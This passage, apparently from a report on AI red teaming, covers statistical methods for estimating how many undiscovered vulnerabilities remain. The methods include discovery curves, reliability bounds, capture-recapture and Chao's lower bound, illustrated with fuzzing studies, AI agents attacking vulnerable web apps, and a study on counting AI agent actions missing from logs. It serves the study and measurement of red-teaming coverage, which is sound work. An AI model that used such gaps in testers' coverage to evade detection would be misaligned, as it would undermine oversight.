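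After 1,000 sessions, testers can expect to have found practically all of the first ten flaws in either pool and about 63% of the second ten, or 6.3 flaws. In pool A, they can also expect to have found about 9.5% of the hardest twenty, or 1.9 flaws. The expected totals are 18.2 flaws for A and 16.3 for B.

| | Pool A (N = 40) | Pool B (N = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| **After 100 sessions** | | |
| Expected number found | 7.5 | 7.3 |
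| Expected share found | 19% | 36% |
| Expected new finds in the next 100 sessions | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| **After 1,000 sessions** | | |
| Expected number found | 18.2 | 16.3 |
| Expected share found | 46% | 82% |
| Expected new finds in the next 100 sessions | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| **After 10,000 sessions** | | |
| Expected number found | 32.6 | 20.0 |
| Expected share found | 82% | almost 100% |
| Expected new finds in the next 100 sessions | 0.07 | less than 0.001 |

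At 1,000 sessions, testers of pool B have found most of its flaws, while testers of pool A have found less than half. Neither team could tell this from its counts. Chance alone moves the number found by about two flaws in pool A and one and a half in pool B, which is as large as the gap between the two counts. The chance of finding exactly 17 flaws is about 17% in pool A and 24% in pool B.

At first, more testing does little to distinguish A from B. The next 100 sessions will produce nothing new about 58% of the time in A and 70% of the time in B. A tester who considers the two pools equally likely and then finds nothing new in those sessions should raise the probability of B only from 50% to about 55%. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) makes the same point about discovery curves for species: "slowing does not mean exhaustion."

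The hardest twenty flaws are half of pool A, but they account for less than 2% of the flaws the first session can be expected to find. After 1,000 sessions, they make up 18 of the roughly 22 flaws still unfound, but only a third of the expected new finds. The rest come from the four or so remaining flaws of middling difficulty, which both pools have. The two pools' counts eventually diverge because A's passes 20 and keeps rising, but A's testers need ten times as many sessions to reach the share that B's testers had found at 1,000. Testers could fit a curve to their early counts to estimate N, but the estimate would depend heavily on what they assumed about the hardest flaws.

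The time since the last discovery is an even worse guide. Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library and recorded each new path it took through the library's code. It found 4,944 paths in the first 12 hours and about 150 in the next 12. A tester who looked only at the time since the last new path would have thought that discovery was speeding up, because that time was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark. If the tester used it to estimate the chance of a new discovery, the estimate could change by a factor of 10,000 within a minute.

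### When sessions are not independent

The formulas assume that sessions are independent and that each flaw's chance of being found stays the same from one session to the next. But testers learn as they work, and many automated tools adapt too. A typical fuzzer keeps the inputs that reached new code and varies them, which makes it more likely to find anything nearby. In Böhme's example, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the library's program statements after ten minutes. An extrapolation that assumed constant probabilities forecast 71.7% at 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3%. From the first hour on, nearly all the forecasts were within a percentage point of the true figure, which fits Böhme's argument that a fuzzer's adaptation has less effect as discoveries become rarer.

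Repeated sessions by one tester can be less likely to find a flaw than the same number of sessions by different testers. Suppose half of all testers have a 2% chance per session of finding a certain flaw, and the other half would never think of it, so the average chance is 1%. If 100 randomly chosen testers each do one session, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is about 63%. If one randomly chosen tester does all 100 sessions, the chance is about 43%. A count of sessions or queries can therefore exaggerate how much independent effort went into a test, especially if one person or program did most of the work.

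### An upper limit on the remaining failure rate

Testers who can't tell pool A from pool B can still put an upper bound on how bad the remaining flaws could be if they have an upper limit on N. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derived such a bound for software whose developers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), Bishop later adapted the bound to separate tests.

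After T tests, a fault with detection probability p has survived with probability (1 − p)^T. Its contribution to the chance of failure on the next test is p(1 − p)^T, the same term that appears in the expected yield. An easy fault would contribute a lot but has probably gone. A very hard one has probably survived but seldom causes a failure. The contribution is greatest in between, at p = 1/(T + 1), where it is slightly less than 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. Adding the contributions of all N original faults gives

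failure rate after T tests < N/(eT).

N includes the repaired faults because the bound applies before anyone knows which faults testing will reveal. The bound holds for any mixture of easy and hard faults, and it halves when the amount of testing doubles.

For pool A after 1,000 sessions, the bound is 40/(2.718 × 1,000), or about 0.0147 failures per session. The expected rate is about 0.0055, so the bound is 2.7 times too high. The bound would be nearly exact if all 40 flaws had a detection probability of about 1/1,000, but the probabilities in pool A vary widely.

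Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the bound is too pessimistic by a factor of about four when the faults' failure rates are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over five powers of ten. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cites earlier research suggesting that real failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which the rates also differ greatly, and derives a less pessimistic bound from that distribution.

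The bound can't be used to show that few flaws remain. A million flaws, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being detected per session, would yield one discovery per thousand sessions, a lower rate than pool B's after 1,000 sessions. A low yield means the next session is unlikely to find a new flaw, provided it resembles the earlier ones, but it puts no limit on N.

The original paper checked the bound against records of real software. In one experiment, three versions of a program contained 31 distinct faults between them, and most times between failures were longer than the minimum the bound predicted. One was much shorter because a repair had introduced a fault. In a telephone switching system, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum. For that system and two others, Bishop and Bloomfield had to guess N as 1.5 times the number of known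 faults. The checks therefore support the shape of the bound more than its exact level.

Its most doubtful assumption for AI red teaming is that the system will receive the same kinds of input in use as in testing. Bishop gives an example of a small program with two branches of equal length. Testers send 99% of their runs down one branch and 1% down the other, while real users split evenly between the two. The neglected branch then runs 50 times as often as it did in testing, and the bound for the whole program rises by a factor of 17. Someone who attacks an AI model can target whatever the testers neglected, so the change could be larger.

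### What real discovery curves look like

Fuzzing produced the first large body of evidence on these curves, because a fuzzer can run millions of tests and record when each discovery happens. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. To estimate how many more vulnerabilities a tester would find with more machines, they rescaled the time of each discovery instead of adding machines. A discovery made after 32 minutes on one machine counted as one made after one minute on 32 machines. This ignores the overhead of coordinating machines, so the real benefit of adding them would be smaller.

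On 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of discoveries. A straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation. Each additional vulnerability therefore required multiplying the effort by a constant factor, which Böhme and Falk call an exponential cost. By contrast, doubling the machines halved the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities again.

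Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with the formula for the expected number of flaws found. For a flaw with detection probability p, the chance of discovery stays near zero until the number of tests n approaches 1/p, then rises quickly and stays near one. If the flaws range evenly from easy to hard on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of effort finds roughly the same number of new flaws. For example, if detection probabilities range evenly over six powers of ten, each tenfold increase in effort would find about a sixth of the flaws. Böhme and Falk simulated a pool of 1,000 flaws spread this way and got a nearly straight line. They describe the simulation as an explanation, not a proof, and note that the law fails if all flaws are equally likely to be found.

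Other data on ordinary software also show that some flaws are much easier to find than others. *Empirical Analysis and Modeling of Black-Box Mutational Fuzzing* (2016) examined 363 distinct bugs revealed by 60,000 fuzzing runs and found that the bugs' chances of discovery had a long tail. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) mentions a seven-day experiment by another team in which the amount of code covered grew roughly logarithmically, although coverage is only a proxy for flaws.

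The evidence for a logarithmic law is narrower than the size of Böhme and Falk's study suggests. They counted vulnerabilities in just 25 programs, and the fuzzer stopped at the first crash in each, so the count could not have kept growing. For the largest set, of 263 programs, they left out those that crashed or stopped producing anything new within minutes. They also removed the example files that normally give a fuzzer a head start, because with those files discovery had often stopped almost at once. These choices make sense for studying growth, but they favor programs that still had plenty to find.

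Some programs also departed from the straight line. On Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic, 64 machines covered no more of the program in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, a library that reads structured documents, coverage unexpectedly sped up. Böhme and Falk extended that test to 90 days and found two phases of logarithmic growth, so a tester extrapolating from the first phase would have missed the second.

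Curves from AI testers can also level off before a search is close to complete. In the Windows kernel study, Grok was finding almost no new bugs by its third block of effort, yet GPT-5.6 Sol found several times as many bugs as Grok did. Grok may well have found nearly everything it could, but many of the remaining flaws had a detection probability near zero for Grok and a much higher one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

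### False positives can hide a plateau

The curves so far assume that every reported finding is real. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, tracked real and false findings separately over time. They had AI agents attack three deliberately vulnerable web applications in which security researchers had identified 108 vulnerabilities. Each agent attacked each application three times, starting from a clean installation and given only the application's address. A language model then compared every reported finding with these 108, and a matching procedure ensured that each vulnerability counted only once.

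The published curves are for Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, its true positives grew almost linearly with time, most clearly on the largest application, which had 60 known vulnerabilities. False positives were much more erratic. In one run on the paygoat application, they accumulated rapidly in the second half, just as true positives began to level off. A similar pattern appeared late in another run.

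The linear growth does not show how close the agent was to finishing. The formula predicts nearly linear growth while n is small compared with 1/p for most flaws. An agent that works through an application page by page could also produce a straight line, which would end abruptly at the last page. No agent in the study found all the known vulnerabilities in a single run, so Claude Code's curves ended with flaws still to find.

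False positives matter because testers usually see only the total number of findings, real and false combined. Suppose reviewers of pool B wrongly accept one finding per 100 sessions. After 1,000 sessions, they would expect to record about 1.35 new findings in the next 100, more than twice the true yield of pool A, even though 82% of B's flaws had already been found. After 10,000 sessions, they would have recorded about 120 findings, of which 20 were real, and the curve of recorded findings would still be rising steadily. The proportion of false findings tends to grow as real discoveries become rarer, so checking a sample of late findings is especially worthwhile.

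When Conde and colleagues merged three runs of one agent, PentAGI running on Claude Sonnet, the merged results contained so many added false positives that a score balancing accuracy and completeness fell below the agent's average for single runs. They caution that some apparent false positives could be real vulnerabilities missing from the list, which would make the true curve steeper than it looks. Their remedy is to have experts periodically review unmatched findings and update the list.

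### Whether catalogues of language model failures grow logarithmically

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, propose a logarithmic law for language models. It concerns ordinary mistakes, such as errors in arithmetic or code, and not security flaws. Their postulate is that within one fixed use of a model, the number of distinct failure modes discovered after T observed failures is at most

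A + σ ln T,

up to a ceiling set by the number of modes that exist. A and σ are constants that depend on the use. Fixing the use means fixing the tasks, tools, users, policies and standards of acceptance, much as a count of vulnerabilities needs a stated scope. Without such limits, they argue, new kinds of failure can appear indefinitely.

Calibrating σ from published catalogues of errors, which list roughly 8 to 20 categories based on 10,000 to 300,000 failures, gives values from 0.87 to 1.85 when A is set to zero. To find q more modes, testers must multiply the number of observed failures by e^(q/σ), if discovery keeps pace with the bound. At σ = 1.85, five more modes require about 15 times as many failures, and ten more require about 220 times as many. The estimate is very sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.87, five more modes would require about 310 times as many.

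The logarithmic form is uncertain. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that the number of distinct words in a text typically grows as a power of its length, with an exponent between 0.4 and 0.6. If the number of failure modes grew the same way, with an exponent of 0.5, going from 17 modes to 22 would take only about 1.7 times as many failures, compared with 15 times under their preferred calibration. Each catalogue reports only its final numbers of categories and failures, a single point that either curve can fit. Researchers also choose the categories, and may stop at around 20 to keep the catalogue readable, however many failures they collect.

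Critical vulnerabilities would be harder to study this way because they are much rarer. The smallest of these catalogues has 10,000 entries. Finding that many critical vulnerabilities would take about 500 million queries at the highest discovery rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's classifiers.

Arbuzov and colleagues say the missing test is to count the failure modes in samples of different sizes from one fixed use. Researchers could draw random samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 failures from a single deployment's log and count the distinct modes in each, using the same labeling rule. Under a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in sample size would add the same number of modes until nearly all had been found. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, each tenfold increase would multiply the total number of modes found by about three.

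## Estimating how many vulnerabilities remain

Early discovery counts can look much the same for a pool of 20 flaws as for a pool of 40, so statisticians have developed ways to estimate the total, N, from other features of the record. Growth models use the timing of discoveries, and capture-recapture uses the overlap between separate searches. Both give a single figure for N but require assumptions about the undiscovered flaws. A third method, developed by the statistician Anne Chao, uses the number of flaws that testers have encountered only once or twice, and it assumes less but gives only a minimum for N.

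### Growth curves

A growth model assumes a formula for the discovery curve, and testers fit it to the times at which they found each flaw. Goel and Okumoto proposed the best-known formula in 1979:

expected number found by time t = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where a is the expected size of the pool and b is the rate at which testers find each flaw. This is the discovery curve for a pool of equally difficult flaws, with time in place of sessions. It levels off at a, so the fitted value of a serves as the estimate of N.

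While bt is small, e^(−bt) is close to 1 − bt, so the curve is close to the line abt. Early data therefore determine only the product ab. Suppose one pool has 20 flaws, each found at a rate of 1% per session, and another has 200, each found at a rate of 0.1%. In both cases ab is 0.2, so testers initially find about one new flaw every five sessions.

| Sessions | Expected finds (a = 20, b = 0.01) | Expected finds (a = 200, b = 0.001) |
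|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 19.0 |

After 50 sessions, testers should expect to have found 39% of the smaller pool and 5% of the larger one. The expected counts differ by only about two flaws, while either count can vary by about three by chance. Testers can tell the pools apart only by how the discovery curve flattens, which becomes clear only after they have found much of the smaller pool.

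Longer testing does not fully solve the problem. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves that the usual estimates of a and b do not converge on the true values even if testing goes on forever. The model treats the number of flaws in a system as random, with an average of a, so testing one system forever would reveal all its flaws but provide only one draw from that distribution. This matters less to testers who want to know N for the system they are testing.

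### Why the estimate can be infinite

An older model, which Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, treats N as fixed. Every flaw adds the same amount, φ, to the rate of discovery. When testers have found i − 1 flaws, they find the next one at a rate of

(N − i + 1)φ.

The gaps between discoveries lengthen as the pool of undiscovered vulnerabilities shrinks. They lengthen quickly in a small pool, because each discovery removes a large fraction of what is left, but barely change in a large one. Maximum likelihood, the standard estimation method, picks the values of N and φ that make the observed gaps most probable.

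Littlewood and Verrall (1981) showed in *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability* exactly when this method breaks down. The estimate of N is infinite if the least-squares line of gap length against position in the sequence is flat or slopes downward. Such data give no evidence that the pool is running out, so the model fits them best with infinitely many flaws that each contribute almost nothing, while the product Nφ stays finite.

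Small changes in the data can greatly change the estimate of N. Suppose testers find four flaws, the first three after gaps of 3, 5 and 4 hours. If the fourth gap is 5 hours, the estimate is about 10. If it is 4 hours, the estimate is about 22, and if it is 3 hours, the estimate is infinite.

*Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model* (Spreij, 1985) showed that when testers have found only a small part of a large pool, the estimate is infinite about half the time, even if the data follow the model perfectly. The gaps between failures hardly lengthen early on, so whether they appear to lengthen or shorten is a matter of chance. Spreij also applied the model to failures in a Dutch aerospace laboratory's software. The estimate of N was 123 after 10 failures, 16 after 14 and 111 after 20. The program went on to fail at least 40 times, so the estimate of 16 was far too low.

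Littlewood and Sofer explain the instability with a graph in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*. If we plot the rate of discovery against the number of flaws found, the model gives a straight line that starts at a height of Nφ and reaches zero at N. The data come from the left end of the line, so they show its starting height fairly well, but a small error in the slope can cause a large error in the estimate of N.

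Their analysis of real failure records shows that the estimate is more often too low than too high. In almost every data set, the model made the software look more reliable than it was, although in one system the estimate was infinite for the first 150 failures. In another system, the estimate of N equaled the number of faults already found from the 25th failure onward, which implied that no faults remained even though the program kept failing.

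Littlewood and Sofer's version of the model starts with a range of plausible values for the initial failure rate and for φ. It produces a probability that the program is perfect, rather than a definite conclusion that it is, and it made better predictions on every dataset they tried. It still assigns all flaws the same φ, which is probably one reason for the excessive optimism. Discovery slows down once testers have found the easy flaws, but if all flaws are assumed to be alike, a slowdown can only mean that few remain.

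### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture comes from wildlife biology. To estimate how many frogs live in a pond, biologists catch some, mark them and release them. They then catch a second sample and count how many have marks. In vulnerability testing, two teams search separately, and the flaws that both find correspond to the marked frogs in the second sample. In a 2015 column for USENIX, an association for computing researchers and engineers, Geer recommended the technique to people who measure software security.

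Suppose team A finds 12 critical flaws and team B finds 10, with 6 in common.

1. Team A found 6 of team B's 10 flaws, or 60%.
2. If team B's flaws are a fair sample of the pool, team A found about 60% of the pool.
3. Team A found 12 flaws, so N is about 12/0.6 = 20.
4. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 distinct flaws, or 80% of 20.

The general formula is

estimate of N = (number A found × number B found) / number both found.

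The estimate is imprecise when the counts are small. Chapman's correction, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, gives 19.4 here. Chance variation in the number of shared flaws affects the estimate more than this correction does. If the teams had 5 flaws in common, the estimate would be 24 and the share found 71%. With 7 in common, the estimate would be 17 and the share found 88%.

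Mistakes in matching have the same effect. If reviewers fail to notice that two differently worded jailbreaks use the same technique, the overlap falls from 6 to 5 and the estimate of N rises by four. If they treat two distinct flaws as one, the estimate falls. The rule for what counts as one vulnerability therefore affects the estimate through both the number of flaws and the overlap.

### When some flaws are hard for everyone

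The calculation also assumes that team B's flaws are a fair sample of the pool. This assumption fails if some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose the teams work independently on a pool of 15 easy flaws, which each team finds with probability 0.8, and 25 hard ones, which each team finds with probability 0.04.

Each team can expect to find 12 easy flaws and 1 hard one. The expected overlap is 15 × 0.8² + 25 × 0.04², or about 9.6 flaws, nearly all of them easy. The estimate of N is then 13 × 13 / 9.64, or about 17.5. Together the teams would find about 16.4 distinct flaws, so they would appear to have found 93% of the pool. N is actually 40, so the true share is 41%.

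More testing makes the estimate look even more reliable without correcting it. If both teams double their testing, the estimate rises only to about 19. The apparent share of vulnerabilities found rises to 98%, but the true share is only 47%.

If both teams have the same chance of finding any given flaw, the estimate is roughly

N / (1 + c²),

where c is the standard deviation of the detection probabilities divided by their average. If all flaws are equally hard to find, c is zero and the estimate is about right. Any variation in difficulty makes the estimate too low. In the example, c² is about 1.28, which cuts the estimate to less than half of N.

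### When testers share blind spots

Testers may also find the same flaws because they work in similar ways. They may have read the same published jailbreaks or used the same tools, for example. Let m be the number of flaws that both teams found, u the number only team A found, v the number only team B found, and z the number neither found. The odds ratio

Γ = mz / (uv)

measures how strongly the two teams' discoveries go together across the pool. It equals 1 if one team's success on a flaw has no bearing on the other's, and it is higher if the teams tend to find the same flaws. Rearranging gives z = Γuv/m. The capture-recapture formula is the special case in which Γ = 1.

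In the first example, m is 6, u is 6 and v is 4. The same observations fit very different pools:

| Odds ratio (Γ) | Flaws neither team found (z) | N | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 24 | 67% |
| 5 | 20 | 36 | 44% |
| 10 | 40 | 56 | 29% |

Two teams can't determine Γ from their results, because they observe m, u and v but not z. Differences in difficulty among the flaws can also raise Γ, even without any contact between the teams. In the pool of easy and hard flaws, Γ is about 20, although the teams worked independently on every flaw.

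AI testers built on one model are especially likely to share blind spots, since they have the same training and tend to try the same approaches. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, cites a benchmark in which models wrote three versions of the same program. Having several versions helps when they fail in different places, but these achieved only 0.43 of the gain that independent versions would have brought. Although the benchmark tested writing programs rather than searching for flaws, it suggests that several copies of an AI tester are much less useful than the same number of independent testers.

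Capture-recapture could have been misleading in the Windows kernel study, where Grok stopped finding new bugs far short of GPT-5.6 Sol's total. Two long Grok runs would probably have found largely the same bugs, so the method would have suggested that the search was nearly complete, when the estimate covered only the bugs Grok could find.

A model may also stop searching too early. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) raises the question of whether a language model reports every vulnerability in a file or stops after the most obvious one. If two testers both stop at the same obvious flaw, the estimate is 1 × 1 / 1 = 1, however many flaws the file contains.

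Testers with different specialties can push the estimate the other way. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) drew its test cases from one organization's bug bounties, penetration tests and internal engineers, and notes that each source tends to reveal certain classes of vulnerability. If each source concentrates on flaws that the others neglect, the overlap will be too small and the estimate of N too high. If there is no overlap at all, as with the two test generators that found 24 failures in business-data agents, the formula divides by zero.

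A team's results can thus make N look too small or too large, and the two biases could cancel out. In AI red teaming, underestimates seem the greater danger because flaws vary widely in difficulty and testers share many methods.

### Chao's lower bound

Chao's method, published in 1987, allows flaws to differ in difficulty. It uses the number of flaws that testers have found exactly once (f1) and exactly twice (f2). A high f1 suggests that testers narrowly missed many other flaws.

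Suppose testers encounter flaw i an average of λᵢ times over the whole test, and the actual number of encounters follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events. Then:

1. Testers miss the flaw with probability e^(−λᵢ), encounter it once with probability λᵢe^(−λᵢ), and encounter it twice with probability λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2.
2. Adding these probabilities over the pool gives the expected numbers of flaws encountered never, once and twice: f0, f1 and f2.
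3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢ))² ≤ (Σ e^(−λᵢ)) × (Σ λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)).
4. This means that f1² ≤ f0 × 2f2, so f0 is at least f1²/(2f2).

Adding the K flaws already found gives

N ≥ K + f1² / (2f2).

The two sides are equal if all flaws are equally hard to find. If testers have found 16 flaws, including 8 found exactly once and 4 found exactly twice, N is at least about 16 + 64/8 = 24, so they have found at most about 67% of the flaws.

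After 1,000 sessions, the counts for pools A and B from the previous section were hard to tell apart. Putting the expected values of f1 and f2 at that point into Chao's formula gives a minimum of about 26 flaws for A and 20 for B. B does have 20 flaws, but A has 40. The estimates correctly show that A has more left to find, but the estimate for A leaves out most of its twenty hardest flaws because testers have encountered few of them even once.

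The inequality holds for expected values, so chance can push the calculated minimum above or below its expected value. In the example with 16 flaws, the minimum would have been about 21 if one of the flaws found once had been found again, and about 30 if one of the flaws found twice had been found only once. The formula is undefined when f2 is zero.

Testers can allow for chance by calculating a lower confidence limit. *Estimating the number of classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) does this for a cholera epidemic in an Indian village, where 55 households had recorded cases, including 32 with one case and 16 with two. Chao's formula gives a minimum of 87 infected households, but the conservative 95% lower limit is only about 69. The paper also derives a series of sharper bounds that use the numbers of items found three times, four times and so on. For 1,825 genes found in a laboratory sample,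 the next bound in the series raises the minimum from about 5,900 genes to about 7,400. The sharper bounds have less bias but are more sensitive to chance.

If testers carry out only a few equal searches, they should multiply the second term of Chao's formula by (T − 1)/T, where T is the number of searches. When two teams find the same number of flaws, the result exactly equals the capture-recapture estimate. That estimate is therefore best understood as a minimum when teams work independently but flaws differ in difficulty.

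Böhme used estimators based on rare discoveries to judge how complete a fuzzing run was. He ran a fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates had fairly little bias and became more accurate as testing went on. But the fuzzer made thousands of discoveries, far more than a search for critical flaws is likely to make. He also estimated only how many behaviors this fuzzer could reach, not how many the program had.

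The method requires records that many testing programs don't keep. If a bug bounty records only the first report of each flaw, every flaw appears to have been found only once. If testers avoid flaws they already know about, f1 will be too high and f2 too low, which makes the supposed minimum too high.

False positives can also inflate the minimum. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues had AI models scan the same code five times under identical conditions. The benchmark, from the security company Snyk, consisted of ten small JavaScript applications in which Snyk's own tool had reported 44 flaws. When a model found one of these flaws, it usually did so consistently. But the models also reported 161 findings that were not among those 44. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 in all five.

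At most 59 of the 161 findings could have appeared exactly twice, so Chao's formula, corrected for five runs, would add at least 43 unseen findings. If most of the singletons (findings that appeared only once) were errors, most of the unseen findings would be errors too. Reviewers need to check singletons with particular care, since a few false ones can change the estimate considerably.

### Why the data give no upper limit

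Pools of different sizes can produce the same data, and better formulas can't fix this. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that even very large samples may not distinguish between reasonable models that imply very different population sizes. Statisticians say that the population size, N, is not identifiable in such cases.

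A later paper, *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004), gives an example in which biologists survey animals on five occasions. It models the animals' detection probabilities in two common ways, with a logit-normal distribution and with a beta distribution.

| Times seen | Share of observed animals, logit-normal | Share of observed animals, beta |
|---|---|---|
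| 1 | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| **Predicted unseen animals per 100 seen** | **83** | **156** |

Biologists who had seen 100 animals would estimate that this was 55% of the population under one model and 39% under the other. They would need an enormous sample to tell which model was right.

In another of Link's examples, two models give exactly the same distribution of data over six surveys, so they can't be distinguished however large the sample. Yet one predicts 22 unseen animals for every 100 seen, and the other predicts 15. Both models give every animal at least a 5% chance of being seen at some point in the study, so excluding nearly undetectable flaws from the pool is not enough to determine how many remain.

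Leaving out flaws that testers are very unlikely to find gives a weak upper limit on N. If every flaw in the pool has at least a 5% chance of being found during the test, testers can expect to find at least 5% of the pool. A team that found 16 flaws could then infer that N was unlikely to be far above 16/0.05 = 320. This limit depends entirely on the 5% assumption, which the results can't confirm.

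Adding more testers helps only if the pool of flaws has a simple structure. Suppose all flaws are either easy or hard, and each of three testers has a different chance of finding each kind. The model then has seven unknowns, which are the fraction of flaws that are easy and six detection probabilities. A discovered flaw can fit one of seven patterns, from "only the first tester found it" to "all three found it". Since the proportions must add up to one, the data supply only six independent numbers for the seven unknowns. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) gives the general version of this count. With four testers, the data supply 14 numbers for nine unknowns, but testers would still have to know that there were only two kinds of flaws.

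*On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation* (2020) shows that a latent class model needs at least twice as many data sources as kinds of items. Published studies have not always met this requirement. The paper cites one that allowed for ten kinds with only three sources. Collecting more data from the same three sources would not have removed the uncertainty.

Mao and Lindsay show that the problem remains even when testers know how often they encountered each flaw. Suppose a pool of 20 flaws gains 1,000 more, each with a one-in-a-million chance of turning up during the entire test. At least 99.9% of the time, testers will find none of the added flaws, and their data will be the same as if those flaws didn't exist. If the testers found 16 flaws, they found 80% of the original pool but only 1.6% of the enlarged one.

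An upper limit on N that is correct 95% of the time for every possible pool would therefore have to be infinite in many cases. Lower limits don't have this problem, because additional hard-to-find flaws can only raise the true N. Mao and Lindsay quote the statistician I. J. Good, who thought one could usually estimate "only an appropriate lower bound to that number."

Some statisticians have defended the standard models. In *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*, Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini replied to Link by proving that N is identifiable within several commonly used families of distributions. In a later paper, Link accepted that this can be true within a family but pointed out that researchers seldom have grounds for choosing one family over another. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection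 probabilities*, argue that the model is technically identifiable if the analysis uses all the information in the data. But they also show that the resulting estimates of the undetected fraction converge to the sharpest lower bound the data allow, which is little help to testers who need an upper limit.

Vulnerability testing data can set an upper limit on the share of flaws that testers have found, but a lower limit requires an additional assumption about how hard the remaining flaws are to find. Chao's bound might justify saying that testers have found no more than about two-thirds of the flaws, for example, but a claim that they have found at least 90% of critical flaws would need that assumption.

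### Trials of capture-recapture

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to estimate how many faults remain after several inspectors have read the same document or code. Eick and colleagues described the approach in 1992, and Petersson and colleagues reviewed ten years of research on it in 2004. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites both for the finding that the method fails when inspectors' results depend on one another.

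Flaws that are hard to find remain a problem when users replace inspectors. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) describes a version of the method by Bucholz and Laplante that relies on users' reports after a product's release. Bucholz and Laplante conceded that their version couldn't account for defects that nobody reports because they seldom appear.

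Researchers have recently applied the idea to AI. Hirashima's 2026 preprint on a method called VSAT uses it to estimate how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is. Theodoro explains that VSAT examines the application through several "lenses", each treated as a separate search. If the same model applies every lens, the searches may miss the same flaws, and a large overlap between their findings would then be weak evidence that the audit was complete. Theodoro also mentions a project that used several AI judges to estimate the number of labeling errors in a dataset. Its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

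Theodoro's own study tested capture-recapture in a setting where the true total was available for comparison. The aim was to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken, including those missing from every log. Two programs replayed recorded sessions of AI agents, and a separate ledger counted every action. The experiment had three incomplete sources of information:

- records of calls from the agent's side
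- access logs from the systems that received the calls
- the final state of the environment, which showed what the agent had changed

The first two sources passed through relays that Theodoro shut down together for 15 to 45 seconds in each run. The third source, the final state, did not depend on the relays, but it did not show actions that the agent had later undone or overwritten. Each run involved 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% were missing from all three sources.

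Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of technical problems, most of which occurred when the laptop went to sleep or ran on battery power. In 269 of the other 277 runs, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions. If the 23 excluded runs count as failures, the success rate is just under 90%, and the results don't show that the method met its 90% target.

When the estimate used only the two sets of logs, its interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions. The same outages had removed records from both sets, so their overlap was a poor guide to how much was missing. The typical interval was 3.6 actions wide, compared with 32 when the final state was included, so the far less accurate estimate looked much more precise.

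In simulations, the method also failed in ways that its results didn't reveal. In one, Theodoro made the logs 20% more likely to lose actions that also couldn't be seen in the final state. The interval then contained the true number in only 19% of trials but was barely wider than before. In one environment, the success rate fell from 95% when every action had an exact identifier to 40% when the method had to match actions by their effects. Vulnerabilities don't come with identifiers, so testers have to match them by judgment.

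Theodoro concludes that people should examine how the logs work to check whether the conditions for a reliable estimate hold, because the estimate itself won't reveal a failure. For red teaming, this would mean asking how the testers differ before looking at how much their findings overlap. Two AI testers built on one model may miss the same flaws, just as the two logs missed the same events during their shared outage. A different kind of tester, such as a person who reads the code around the model, could serve the same purpose as the final state.

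Where testers can't establish independence, they can report a range based on a stated limit for the odds ratio. Theodoro tried this on the same 277 runs. With independence assumed, the interval contained the true number in 250 of them. Allowing an odds ratio of up to 1.5 raised this to 271 but made the intervals about two-thirds wider. For the two teams that found 12 and 10 flaws, allowing an odds ratio between 1 and 5 would give a range of 20 to 36 for N and 44% to 80% for the share found. These ranges don't account for chance.

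The logs were probably a much easier case than a pool of vulnerabilities would be. Few actions were missing from all three sources, and the odds ratio needed to give the correct total had a median of 1.04, compared with about 20 in the pool of 15 easy and 25 hard flaws.

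## Tests in which the total is known

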